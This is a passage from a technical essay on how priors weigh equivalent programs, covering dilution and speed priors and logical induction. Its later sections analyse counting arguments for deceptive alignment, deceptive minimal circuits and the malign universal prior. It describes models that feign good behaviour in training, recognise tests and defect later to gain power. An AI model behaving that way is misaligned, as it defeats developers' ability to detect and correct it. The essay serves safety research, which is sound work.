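|---|---|---|---|
| Neither matters | 1 | 0.05% | 25% |
| Only distance matters | 1 | 0.05% | 25% |
| Only floor area matters | 1,023 | 49.95% | 25% |
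| Both matter | 1,023 | 49.95% | 25% |

If only distance matters, the data must outweigh prior odds of 1,023 to 1 in favour of "only floor area". An eleventh measurement of floor area would roughly double these odds, although it adds no new hypothesis. A *dilution prior* avoids this by giving each group a fixed weight and dividing it among the group's members.

Real models are rarely exact duplicates, so George also suggests methods based on similarity. One method sets each model's weight in proportion to the sum of its distances from all other models. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each. As the distance between the second and third shrinks to zero, the weights approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

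This rule reduces the effect of duplicates but does not eliminate it. In the earlier example of three equally distant models, adding thousands of copies of one model raises the combined weight of that model and its copies from 1/3 to nearly 1/2, and lowers the other two to about 1/4 each.

Dilution can mislead a statistician who is selecting variables. A common rule keeps each variable whose probability of being in the model exceeds 1/2. Suppose the data make it 90% probable that floor area matters but can't distinguish the ten measurements. Each measurement is then in about half of the relevant models, so its probability is only about 45% and the rule drops all ten. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes how the rule puts variables with near-copies at a disadvantage.

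The choice of prior may have little effect on forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher in which a uniform prior and two kinds of dilution prior predicted about equally well but led to very different conclusions about which variables belonged in the model. Another approach, *stacking*, chooses the model weights that give the combined forecast the best score on held-out data. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls it immune to duplication. Adding a copy of a model makes no new combined forecast possible, so nobody has to identify the duplicates.

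George argues for dilution only when we average or search over many models. When we compare just two, the result shouldn't depend on whether a third resembles one of them.

### When many programs make a function simple

The opposite view, which underlies Soares's alt-complexity, is that a function can be simple because many programs compute it, since most of the bits in each program could have been different without changing the function.

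Lattimore and Hutter defend counting all programs by combining Occam's razor with a principle they attribute to Epicurus, to keep every hypothesis consistent with the data. They add that the choice is more philosophical than practical, because the shortest program for a string usually has nearly as much weight as all its programs together. Their point is fair for strings and universal machines, up to the usual constant, but it doesn't apply to regression, where no single model can replace the 1,023 models of floor area and their number grows with every new measurement.

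Whether a prior should count every program that computes the same function depends on why there are so many. Suppose a factory loads each of its devices with a random 100-bit program, and we observe the outputs of one device. A function computed by 1,000 of these programs is then 1,000 times as common among the devices as a function computed by only one, so a forecaster who ignored the duplicates would do worse. The ten measurements of floor area, by contrast, exist because someone recorded them. Their number isn't evidence of what determines house prices, so it shouldn't affect the prior.

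Physical laws fit neither case well. Nobody knows of a process that produced them by drawing a program at random, but the many equivalent ways of writing them aren't an accident of record-keeping either. The argument for using $W$ for physical laws rests mainly on the intuition that arbitrary conventions shouldn't count against a theory.

### Logical omniscience

A reasoner can treat equivalent programs as one hypothesis only if it knows that they are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide program equivalence in general. Ordinary probability theory has the same problem, because it requires $B$ to be at least as probable as $A$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, and so requires logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities. A reasoner that always meets these requirements must be *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its assumptions.

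Suppose a computer has sorted a million numbers with merge sort and found that the 500,000th is 7, while bubble sort is still running on the same list. It follows from the programs and the list that bubble sort will also put 7 there, so probability theory requires certainty about this, even from someone who hasn't worked out that both programs sort. The summed prior doesn't solve this problem, because although it makes grouping unnecessary, computing it still requires the outputs of all the programs.

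*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical statements before they are proved or refuted. It treats a statement's probability as the market price of a share that is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Each day, a theorem prover adds to its list of theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

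The algorithm that produces such prices lists all these traders and caps each one's losses at various budgets. It combines them into one large trader, in which the $k$th trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells there is a price at which it does neither. The list may contain the same trader many times under different programs, but this doesn't affect the guarantee.

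Suppose the theory proves that two statements are equivalent, but their prices settle at 60 and 50 cents. A trader can wait for the proof and then, every day, buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. The two shares are worth the same whether the statements are true or false, so the trader gains 10 cents a day without risk. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so Garrabrant and colleagues can show that its prices converge and that provably equivalent statements have the same price in the limit.

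The prices of equivalent statements can also become close long before a proof of their equivalence is found. Suppose an algorithm can quickly write down a sequence of pairs of statements, and the two statements in each pair are provably equivalent in the theory. Then the difference between the prices of the $n$th pair on day $n$ tends to zero, even if the proof for that pair takes far longer than $n$ days to find.

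Logical induction can therefore learn to expect two programs to agree on each input, even when their equivalence can't be proved. The earlier example compared a program that always returns 0 with one that returns 1 only if its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1. A consistent theory can't prove that they agree on every input, but it can prove that they agree on any particular input, since that only requires running both. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to "they agree on input $n$" therefore tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Its probability for "they agree on every input" does not tend to 1, because a logical inductor never becomes certain, even in the limit, of a statement that the theory can't prove.

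The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee reasonable beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are replaced with zeros, or if its prices are changed in any other way on finitely many days. It may therefore treat two equivalent programs very differently for the next billion days.

There is also no computable deadline by which the price of every theorem must be close to \$1. If there were, we could decide whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the deadline on which the price was still too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem settles below \$1. But no algorithm can decide which statements are theorems of a theory that can describe all computations.

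### The speed prior

Some priors treat equivalent programs differently on purpose. The main example is the *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 as a computable alternative to the universal prior. It lowers a program's weight if the program is slow. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's version and a simpler one of their own:

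$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length.

This penalty is mild. On a million numbers, bubble sort makes about 50,000 times as many comparisons as merge sort, which corresponds to 15.6 bits. With the lengths from the opening example, bubble sort's lead would shrink from 300 bits to about 284. Merge sort would overtake it only on lists longer than any that could exist.

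Two general results justify the name. The strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/t$, because the prior divides the weight of every program that prints one of them by more than $t$. Also, if some program prints the first $n$ bits of a sequence within $f(n)$ steps, programs whose running time grows faster than $f(n)$ contribute a share of the weight that approaches zero as $n$ increases. Under the universal prior, by contrast, the ratio between the weights of two programs that print the same sequence does not change as $n$ increases.

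Under $S_{Kt}$, we can still group equivalent programs and add up their weights without changing any prediction. But the total also depends on how fast the programs run, so the function they compute doesn't determine it alone.

Schmidhuber's version also replaces $2^{-|p|}$ in the formula with $2^{-2|p|}$, up to a constant factor, so each extra bit divides a program's weight by four instead of two. Soares's argument that arbitrary conventions carry no penalty therefore fails under this prior, because $2^b$ variants don't offset the $b$ extra bits that each one needs. The argument works under $S_{Kt}$ if all the variants run equally fast.

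A speed prior predicts well if the data have a fast source. If a program of $K$ bits prints the first $n$ bits of the data within $n^c$ steps, $S_{Kt}$ gives these bits a weight of at least $2^{-K}/n^c$. A predictor that always predicts the more probable bit then makes at most $K + c\log_2 n$ mistakes, by the same halving argument as for the universal prior. For a 100-bit program that runs in $n^2$ steps, the bound is about 140 mistakes in a million bits, compared with 100 under the universal prior. Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for random data whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time.

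These priors are still slow to compute. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time and $S_{Kt}$ doubly exponential time, and that neither can be computed in polynomial time.

The preference for speed is an assumption about the data. If the fastest program for a sequence takes $2^n$ steps to print $n$ bits, the bound on mistakes becomes $K + n$, which is uninformative because no predictor can make more than $n$ mistakes on $n$ bits.

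## Counting arguments about inner optimizers in trained models

A prior over functions assigns no probabilities to claims about how a program works. Some of the most disputed forecasts about AI are such claims, about the programs that training encodes in a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what happens if such a program is itself an optimizer, which searches possible plans or outputs for those that score well on some objective. They call this *mesa-optimization*. The objective of the *inner optimizer* may differ from the training objective, such as giving correct answers.

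A particular concern is *deceptive alignment*, in which the model understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to another goal. Suppose a model's goal is to collect as many gold coins as possible over the next century, and it understands that training changes models that perform badly. Its best plan is to do whatever training rewards until nobody can change it, and then go after coins. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates a probability of about 25% that ordinary training would produce a model that performs well largely as part of a strategy for gaining power later. The estimate assumes a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than humans and trained on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start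 scheming in this way at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of their disagreement is about the counting argument for scheming.

### What the argument counts

Call a model honest if it does well in training because it has the intended goal. The *counting argument* then runs as follows:

1. Training judges a model only by its behaviour on the training inputs, so it can't distinguish between models that behave equally well there.
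2. A model with almost any long-term goal behaves well in training, if it understands the training process and expects to gain from getting through it.
3. An honest model needs the intended goal, or one very close to it.
4. So, among the models that do well in training, more are deceptive than honest.
5. So training will probably produce a deceptive model.

Hubinger (2022), in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates steps 2 to 4 with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, and there is essentially only one way to be like that. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. There can be several Luthers, because there are several copies and readings of the Bible. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects to be punished if he doesn't. A huge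 number of Pascals are possible, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about the long term.

Steps 2 and 3 count goals, but step 4 is about models. The same goal can occur in many models, and the number of models per goal may vary enormously. Step 5 converts the counts to probabilities, which works only if training is about equally likely to produce each thing counted.

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument. The strict version is that, other things equal, training should select a schemer because there are "more" of them. The weaker, "hazy" version is that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. These "ways" could be goals, weight settings or paths training might take. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more compelling but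 admits it is "not especially principled".

Hubinger's talk also has a version that compares lengths. It divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. Honest and deceptive models need the same world model and procedure, so the model with the shorter objective is simpler overall. An honest model must specify the intended objective, or at least a way of finding it, while a deceptive one needs only an objective like "gold coins". Carlsmith notes in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that simplicity here means the length of code.

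Step 5 also assumes that the course of training doesn't matter much. Hubinger's talk gives evidence for and against this. When researchers fine-tuned copies of one language model on the same data, the copies sometimes generalized very differently, which suggests that the course matters. The match that Mingard and colleagues found between training and random sampling suggests the opposite. If the course does matter, Hubinger has a separate argument that doesn't rely on counting. A half-trained model may already pursue some crude goal, such as getting coins in the current game. Extending that goal to the distant future is a small change, and it immediately gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about what training rewards.

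### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict neural networks never generalize. To generalize, a network must compute a fairly specific function, and there are far more functions that fit the training data but do almost anything on other inputs.

They work this out for an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

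$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

A function drawn at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the other problems right. Fewer than 1 in $10^{184{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions get at least half of those problems right, but the network did generalize.

Training can also find the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for mistakes on a second set of data. The resulting networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many were close in weight space to the networks that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, the nearby bad networks scored below 53% and the ordinary network scored 98.5%, on a test where guessing scores 50%.

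Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. As with Hutter's ravens, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox as its example. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, but 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is produced.

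In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger replied that the argument should count programs or weight settings rather than functions, and that simple functions have many more of those. In the addition example, suppose a model is a text of 100,000 bits, and a program can leave part of the text unused. A program that adds takes perhaps 1,000 bits, which leaves 99,000 free. A table of the 992 examples takes 27 bits for each problem and 15 for each sum, or 41,664 bits in total, which leaves at most 58,336 free. Even if every setting of those free bits gave different answers to the other problems, the texts that add would outnumber the texts with a table by more than $2^{40{,}000}$ to 1.

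So a count over texts predicts generalization, and the overfitting objection doesn't refute it. But the prediction is much weaker for inputs that differ from the training data in some simple way. "Add, but return 0 if a number has five digits" agrees with addition on all the training examples and may need only 20 more bits. The texts that add correctly everywhere then outnumber the texts with this flaw by only about a million to one. Deceptive models have the same structure, since they behave well until they recognize an opportunity that never came up in training.

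### A toy count

A small example shows how the unit of counting can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a model's goal and its use of that goal take up 20 bits, and all models share everything else:

- An honest model needs 6 particular bits to specify the intended goal, and ignores the other 14.
- A deceptive model needs 10 particular bits, which make it plan for the long term, and reads the other 10 as the number of its goal. All 1,024 goals lead to perfect behaviour in training.
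- Outside training there is one situation, with eight possible actions. One of them is the honest action. Each of the eight is the best action for 128 of the 1,024 goals.

| What we count | Honest | Deceptive | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 1,024 | deceptive |
| Functions | 1 | 7 | deceptive |
| Texts | 16,384 | 1,024 | honest |
| Texts, if the intended goal needs 14 bits | 64 | 1,024 | deceptive |

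The second row lists only seven deceptive functions because the eighth is the same as the honest one. If training picks a text at random from those that perform well, the probability of getting a deceptive model is 1/17 in the third row and 16/17 in the fourth. Both rows have the same numbers of goals and functions.

The number of possible goals doesn't affect the number of texts. With 8 possible goals instead of 1,024, a deceptive model would use 3 bits for its goal and ignore 7, which again gives 1,024 texts. If an honest model needs $h$ particular bits and a deceptive one needs $d$ apart from its goal, the ratio of deceptive to honest texts is $2^{h-d}$. Steven Byrnes similarly replied to Belrose and Pope that "The goal is" is a shorter text than "The goal is helpfulness", and that whatever bits come next can specify the goal. Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight everything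 by simplicity. In this example, counting goals adds nothing, because the ratio depends only on the two lengths.

The rule for weighting a class can also reverse the conclusion. Hubinger's talk approximates each class by its simplest member. In the last row, the honest text needs 14 particular bits, while each deceptive text needs 20, including its goal. Comparing only the simplest members therefore favours honesty by 64 to 1, but the full count favours deception by 16 to 1. Hubinger's approximation is good if some long-term goal has a very short description, but in this example all goals have descriptions of equal length.

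The case for deception therefore depends on whether $h$ is larger than $d$ in real networks. Hubinger expects it to be larger for complicated tasks, because the description of the intended goal grows with the task, while the deceptive model's instructions stay the same length. But a deceptive model must be able to work out what its trainers want, and an honest model could use the same knowledge. It would then have to store only a pointer to the right part of its world model and aim at what it finds there. Hubinger grants this (the Luther case) but thinks that a precise enough pointer is still longer than "gold coins". Nobody has measured either length. Hubinger considers it unclear whether honest models are at a disadvantage of 10 bits or 10,000, which correspond to odds against them of about 1,000 to 1 and $2^{10{,}000}$ to 1.

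### Evidence about what training selects

For real networks, the comparison also depends on how training chooses among weight settings, since a weight setting isn't a text with unused bits. Belrose and Pope give some reasons to expect training to disfavour scheming. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This is weak evidence about capable models, which already have to respond to small differences in their input, such as a "not" in a sentence.

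In a video game experiment that bears more directly on goals, a network learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still went right and ignored it. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, even though countless other strange strategies would also have fitted those games. Byrnes replied that such a network is far too simple to scheme. For a model that can scheme, every long-term goal fits the training data, so varied examples can't rule out the wrong goals one by one as they did for the coin.

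The exchange continued in 2026 in the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter proposed counting all the weight settings of a very large network. The commenter argued that only a vanishingly small share of the settings that give a superintelligent system would give a friendly one, so making friendly ones likely would require building a lot of specific information into the distribution over weights. The essay's author thought this was a more reasonable starting point than counting goals, but offered an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any produce legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution doesn't draw DNA sequences at random.

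The analogy shows that a selection process can usually produce outcomes that are a tiny share of the possibilities. It doesn't show that training usually produces friendly models. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further the thing counted is from how training works. By that standard, counting parameter settings, each weighted by how likely training is to reach it, would give much better evidence than counting goals, but nobody knows how to do this for deception.

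### Which models an equivalence relation merges

Deceptive and honest models that give the same outputs on the training inputs are in the same equivalence class, so only the prior can favour one over the other. Hubinger's talk gives a harmless example. If every training image shows either a blue shape of one kind or a red shape of another, a network could learn to sort by colour or by shape. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but networks always learn colour.

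Developers can make this relation finer by giving the model fake opportunities to misbehave and seeing whether it takes them. Hubinger expects this to expose some early deceptive models but not more capable ones, which may recognize the tests. A deceptive model that recognizes every test behaves like an honest model on all of them, so the two stay in the same class however many tests developers add. Retraining a model that fails a test may also only make it more cautious about when to defect.

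When equivalence requires agreement on all inputs, the two models count as different if they ever act differently. In the toy count, 896 of the 1,024 deceptive texts choose a dishonest action outside training. The other 128 have goals for which the honest action happens to be best, so they compute the same function as the honest texts. With the numbers in the third row, the model has a 5.9% probability of being internally deceptive and a 5.1% probability of ever misbehaving. A prior over functions gives only the probability of misbehaving.

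Whether the 128 texts are deceptive depends on what a goal is. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. That makes goals extensional, so these texts have the same goal as the honest ones. Hubinger and colleagues use a definition that depends on whether the model contains a search and an objective, which makes deception intensional. The function a model computes is enough to predict what the finished model will do. But developers often keep training a model, and because training changes the weights rather than the function directly, two models that compute the same function may react differently to the same further training.

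Under either view of goals, the function a program computes doesn't determine whether the program contains a search process. Suppose a route planner covers 1,000 towns and returns the next town on the shortest route. One version stores a map and searches it, which might take 100,000 bits. Another stores the answer for each of the 999,000 pairs of towns at 10 bits each, which takes about 10 million bits. Both versions compute the same function, but only the first searches. A table can replace a search on any finite set of inputs. The program prior gives nearly all the weight of this equivalence class to the shorter version, which searches. Merging the two versions discards that information.

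An inner search also doesn't determine which goal best describes a model's behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more proposals to choose from, the system finds plans that exploit the second network's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. It doesn't start to scheme against lawyers.

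### Minimal circuits

A deceptive model uses computation to work out that it should behave well, so one way to avoid deception may be to look for the model that computes least. Like the speed prior, this approach deliberately treats equivalent programs differently. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, Christiano (2018) asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a *daemon*, a system with its own aims that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT, so its number of gates measures how much it computes.

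Christiano's intuition is that the smallest circuit that predicts well can't contain a harmful inner optimizer. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, and the result is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave out that part and just predict well. This is hard to prove because the useful computation may be so entangled with the rest, as in a deliberately scrambled program, that no efficient procedure can extract it. The smaller circuit might then exist even though nobody could efficiently construct it from the larger one.

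Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that a minimal circuit can be deceptive after all, under two assumptions:

1. For some collection of tasks, the smallest circuit with a given average score works by learning. It searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it. The tasks might all have the form "classify this image according to these examples".
2. On at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.

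We can combine the collection into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The expected score on the combined task is the average score on the collection, so the same circuit is the smallest one for the combined task, and it behaves deceptively on some inputs. A small circuit may search for short policies because they are easy to find, even if a short policy runs more slowly because it wastes computation on deception.

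The argument depends almost entirely on its two assumptions. As one commenter pointed out, the proof uses no fact about deception or about search. The same proof shows, for any property, that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks has that property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with that property.

Another commenter doubted the first one, because a circuit could store good policies for all the tasks instead of learning them. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure can handle any number of them. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and the learning procedure takes a million, learning needs fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. This rules out a plain table of policies, but a circuit could also combine shared rules of thumb that solve the tasks directly, and no one has shown that learning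 would need fewer gates than such a circuit.

How much freedom the task leaves also matters. If it specifies the correct output for every input, all circuits that solve it are equivalent, so a daemon among them would produce the same outputs as any other solution, and choosing the smallest circuit could affect only the inner workings. Christiano and Hubinger both allow for less than perfect performance. A circuit that must be right on 99.9% of a million equally likely inputs can output anything on 1,000 of them and on every input outside the task.

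## Adversarial programs in the universal prior

Agents with their own aims could also appear in the universal prior $M$, without any training. $M$ includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. If intelligent beings evolve in one of these universes, and the program prints part of what happens there, the beings can influence $M$'s predictions. Christiano's essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) argues that such programs are probably the largest part of $M$ whenever someone uses it for an important decision. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in more detail. A prior is *malign* if beings with their own aims control a substantial share of its predictions in cases that matter.

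Suppose we use $M$ to predict the next bits from a camera. An *honest program* simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. It needs the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a rule that locates the camera. A *simulating program* runs a different, simpler universe and prints what happens at one place in that universe, called the *output channel*. The universe's inhabitants, the *simulators*, notice that their laws are simple and infer that their universe has noticeable weight in $M$. They look for people in other universes who rely on $M$, and find us. They then write our camera's data into the output channel until they reach a prediction they want to change, and write something else.

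Such a detour can be the shortest way to produce the data. Xu illustrates this with a version of Python in which one must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 1,000 letters then takes 10,000. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so writing exec the long way and putting the original program in quotes takes only about 1,040. Nearly all of the shortest programs in the modified language therefore use exec to run ordinary Python, and would lose any safety features that only the modified language had.

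The argument needs six premises:

1. $M$ penalizes a program's length but not its running time.
2. Some short program simulates a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and try to do so through $M$.
4. Someone uses $M$, or something close to it, for an important decision, and the simulators can work out what data that person has.
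5. The simulators can control a place that a short rule reads.
6. Producing the data this way doesn't take many more bits than producing them honestly.

Unlike the adding program in the last section that fails on five-digit numbers, the simulating program needs no extra bits to deviate after predicting well, because it contains no instruction to deviate. The simulators decide to deviate, and their decision follows from the laws and starting conditions that the program needs anyway.

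### Counting the bits

Xu estimates the length of a program for a suitable universe using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule. The rule takes 6 bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and an output channel takes 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure is a guess because nobody knows which patterns lead to life.

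Xu compares this with the data that the user would condition on, which is at least a million bytes. The comparison is not very informative, because the honest program may also be far shorter than the data. What matters is the difference in length between the two programs. The simulating program needs more than 128 bits, because the simulators could print data for many other users and the program has to single out our camera. In the example in the next table, only the 128-bit figure comes from Xu.

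| What the bits specify | Honest program | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|
| The simulators' universe and output channel | 0 | 128 |
| Our universe | 300 | 270 |
| The camera within our universe | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 498 |

The simulators save 30 bits on our universe because they ignore everyone whose version of $M$ gives them little weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of $M$ that favours the simulators, which would save 20 to 30 bits. They save 100 bits on the camera because they consider only data that feed into important decisions, whereas the honest program must specify the camera's location among all the places in the universe. The simulating program is shorter whenever these savings exceed the number of bits needed to specify the simulators' universe.

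### Posterior odds and equivalent programs

Now suppose that only the following programs fit the first million bits from the camera. Weights are in units of $2^{-500}$.

| Program | Length | Number of texts | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, written differently | 502 | 20 | 5 |
| Simulating, never deviates | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulating, deviates at the next bit | 498 | 1 | 4 |

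The first three rows compute the same function, so they form one equivalence class with weight 8. The deviating program has weight 4. The odds have stayed at 2 to 1 for a million bits because both classes gave each bit probability 1. At the next bit, $M$ gives the deviation a probability of 1/3. If the camera then shows the honest bit, that rules out the deviating program, but someone may already have acted on the prediction.

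Summing the weights of equivalent programs can't remove this problem, because it leaves every prediction of $M$ unchanged. But the danger is smaller than the simulators' share of the weight suggests. Simulators produce half of the weight in the table (6 out of 12), but the probability of a deviation is only 1/3, because simulators that never deviate belong to the honest class and don't harm prediction.

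Keeping only the shortest program in each class changes the odds. In the table, the honest class would keep a weight of 1 and the deviating program its 4, raising the probability of a deviation from 1/3 to 4/5. If the 20 longer variants were instead 500-bit variants of the deviating program, the summed weights would be 24 to 3 in favour of deviation, and keeping only the shortest programs would lower its probability slightly, from 8/9 to 4/5.

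Adding unused code, like adding comments in the earlier example, can't make either class of programs outweigh the other. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* considers a 1,000-bit program extended with a marker and 1,000 bits of unused code. There are $2^{1000}$ such extensions, but each is so long that, with a 10-bit marker, together they add only 1/1,024 of the original program's weight. The odds depend on how many substantially different short programs each class has, and no algorithm can determine this in general.

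Changing the machine can also shift the odds in either direction. Xu discusses making the machine depend on precise historical data, so that the simulators can't easily predict which version of $M$ we will use. In the example, they would lose their 30-bit saving, and the odds in favour of the honest class would rise from 2:1 to about 2 billion:1. This assumes that simulators in different universes can't coordinate and that precise history is hard to simulate, which may not be true in universes with vast computing power.

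### Can the simulators reach the output?

The simplest rule for reading the Game of Life might print one cell from the first step onward, long before any life exists to control it. Xu replies, following Christiano, that the honest program must also skip billions of years before the camera starts recording, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.

Cohen raises a more basic problem in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, which is that nothing inside a simulated universe reveals what the program prints. For example, a Turing machine with 10 states that reads three tapes of zeros and ones has 80 combinations of state and symbols. In each, it may print 0, print 1 or print nothing, so there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The simulators cannot guess the rule better than chance, however intelligent they are.

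Christiano replies in the comments that none of these simple rules would print a camera's data either. A rule that reads a hard drive as it moves through space needs many additional states. Christiano expects far more rules of that complexity to read something an advanced civilization can control, such as the highest-energy events in its universe, than to read a hard drive. The simulators can write the same data in many such places without knowing which one the rule reads. They also needn't devote their civilization to this, since doing it with a probability of only 1% is equivalent to adding about 7 bits of complexity.

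Christiano grants that the camera has the advantage of existing earlier in history, when a rule that looks for interesting structures has fewer to choose from. He is right that the simulators need only do better than the camera, not guess the correct rule. But we still have only intuition about whether they do, since nobody has written out either kind of rule in any language.

### What the simulators can compute

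In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the simulators live in a computable universe, so they can't compute $M$ or simulate anyone who uses it. They could influence $M$, but they couldn't predict how people use it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such an approximation would probably favour fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe is extremely slow, so the simulators probably couldn't influence the approximation.

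One commenter replied that exact simulation isn't necessary, just as an expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that small errors may grow because $M$ contains the simulators, who are trying to predict $M$.

The difficulty is smaller for the first use of $M$ than for later ones. If the user's universe is computable, an ordinary simulation can reproduce everything the camera recorded before anyone consulted $M$. The simulators then have to estimate only the effects of their prediction. Later data depend on how the user acted on $M$'s uncomputable answers, and the simulators would have to guess those answers.

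The simulators also have other uses for their computing power. Xu thinks they might still find the effort worthwhile, because the effort required is roughly fixed while there are many universes to influence. A speed prior would penalize them, but it would also penalize the honest program, which simulates a universe too. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter proposed using only programs below a fixed length and running time. This would bound the total number of mistakes relative to any sufficiently fast predictor. Another commenter replied that a time limit would probably exclude our own universe as a hypothesis. The best remaining program might be a general learning method with its own prior and possibly its own aims.

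### How long the influence lasts

The limit on $M$'s total number of mistakes also limits how many the simulators can cause. If the honest class has a share $h$ of the remaining weight, a predictor that names the more probable bit makes at most $\log_2(1/h)$ further mistakes, by the halving argument used earlier. With the summed weights in the table, $h$ is 2/3, so the predictor makes no further mistakes. If the deviating programs had $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest class, it could make about 100.

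A hundred mistakes in a million predictions is a low error rate, but the simulators can choose when to make them. A commenter on Wyeth's essay noted that the simulators can also make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take. If nobody takes those actions, no observation contradicts the predictions, as with the dogmatic prior above. The limit also assumes that a computable process generates the data, and this assumption may fail once people act on $M$'s predictions.

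Wyeth argues that the simulators lose weight over time even if they deviate only at important moments. These are moments with short descriptions, and there are fewer than 2,048 descriptions of 10 bits or less, so such moments become rare. Each one that passes without a deviation rules out the programs that would have deviated there. In a comment Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could compensate by abandoning old simulations and starting new ones from the current state of the user's world.

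Comparing class weights settles part of this dispute. Programs that first deviate at different times belong to different classes, and the weights of all classes add up to at most 1. The total weight of the programs that deviate only after step $t$ therefore approaches zero as $t$ grows, however often the simulators start again. If the data are computable, the weight of the honest class doesn't shrink, so it eventually outweighs them. But this may take longer than any computable bound, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

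The influences of simulators with different aims may partly cancel out. If simulators with half of the deviating weight in the table favored the honest next bit, that bit would have probability 10/12 instead of 8/12. Xu doubts that the cancellation would be complete, because each extra bit halves a universe's weight, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision.

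### Whether the universal prior is to blame

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior only complicates a point about simulations. Suppose humanity must either fight a war with aliens or accept their demands, and an honest AI oracle predicts whether humanity's president will approve of the decision ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons that simulated oracles at such moments far outnumber real oracles, and that most simulators would favour the aliens. In those simulations the president will appear to approve of accepting the demands, so the oracle predicts approval.

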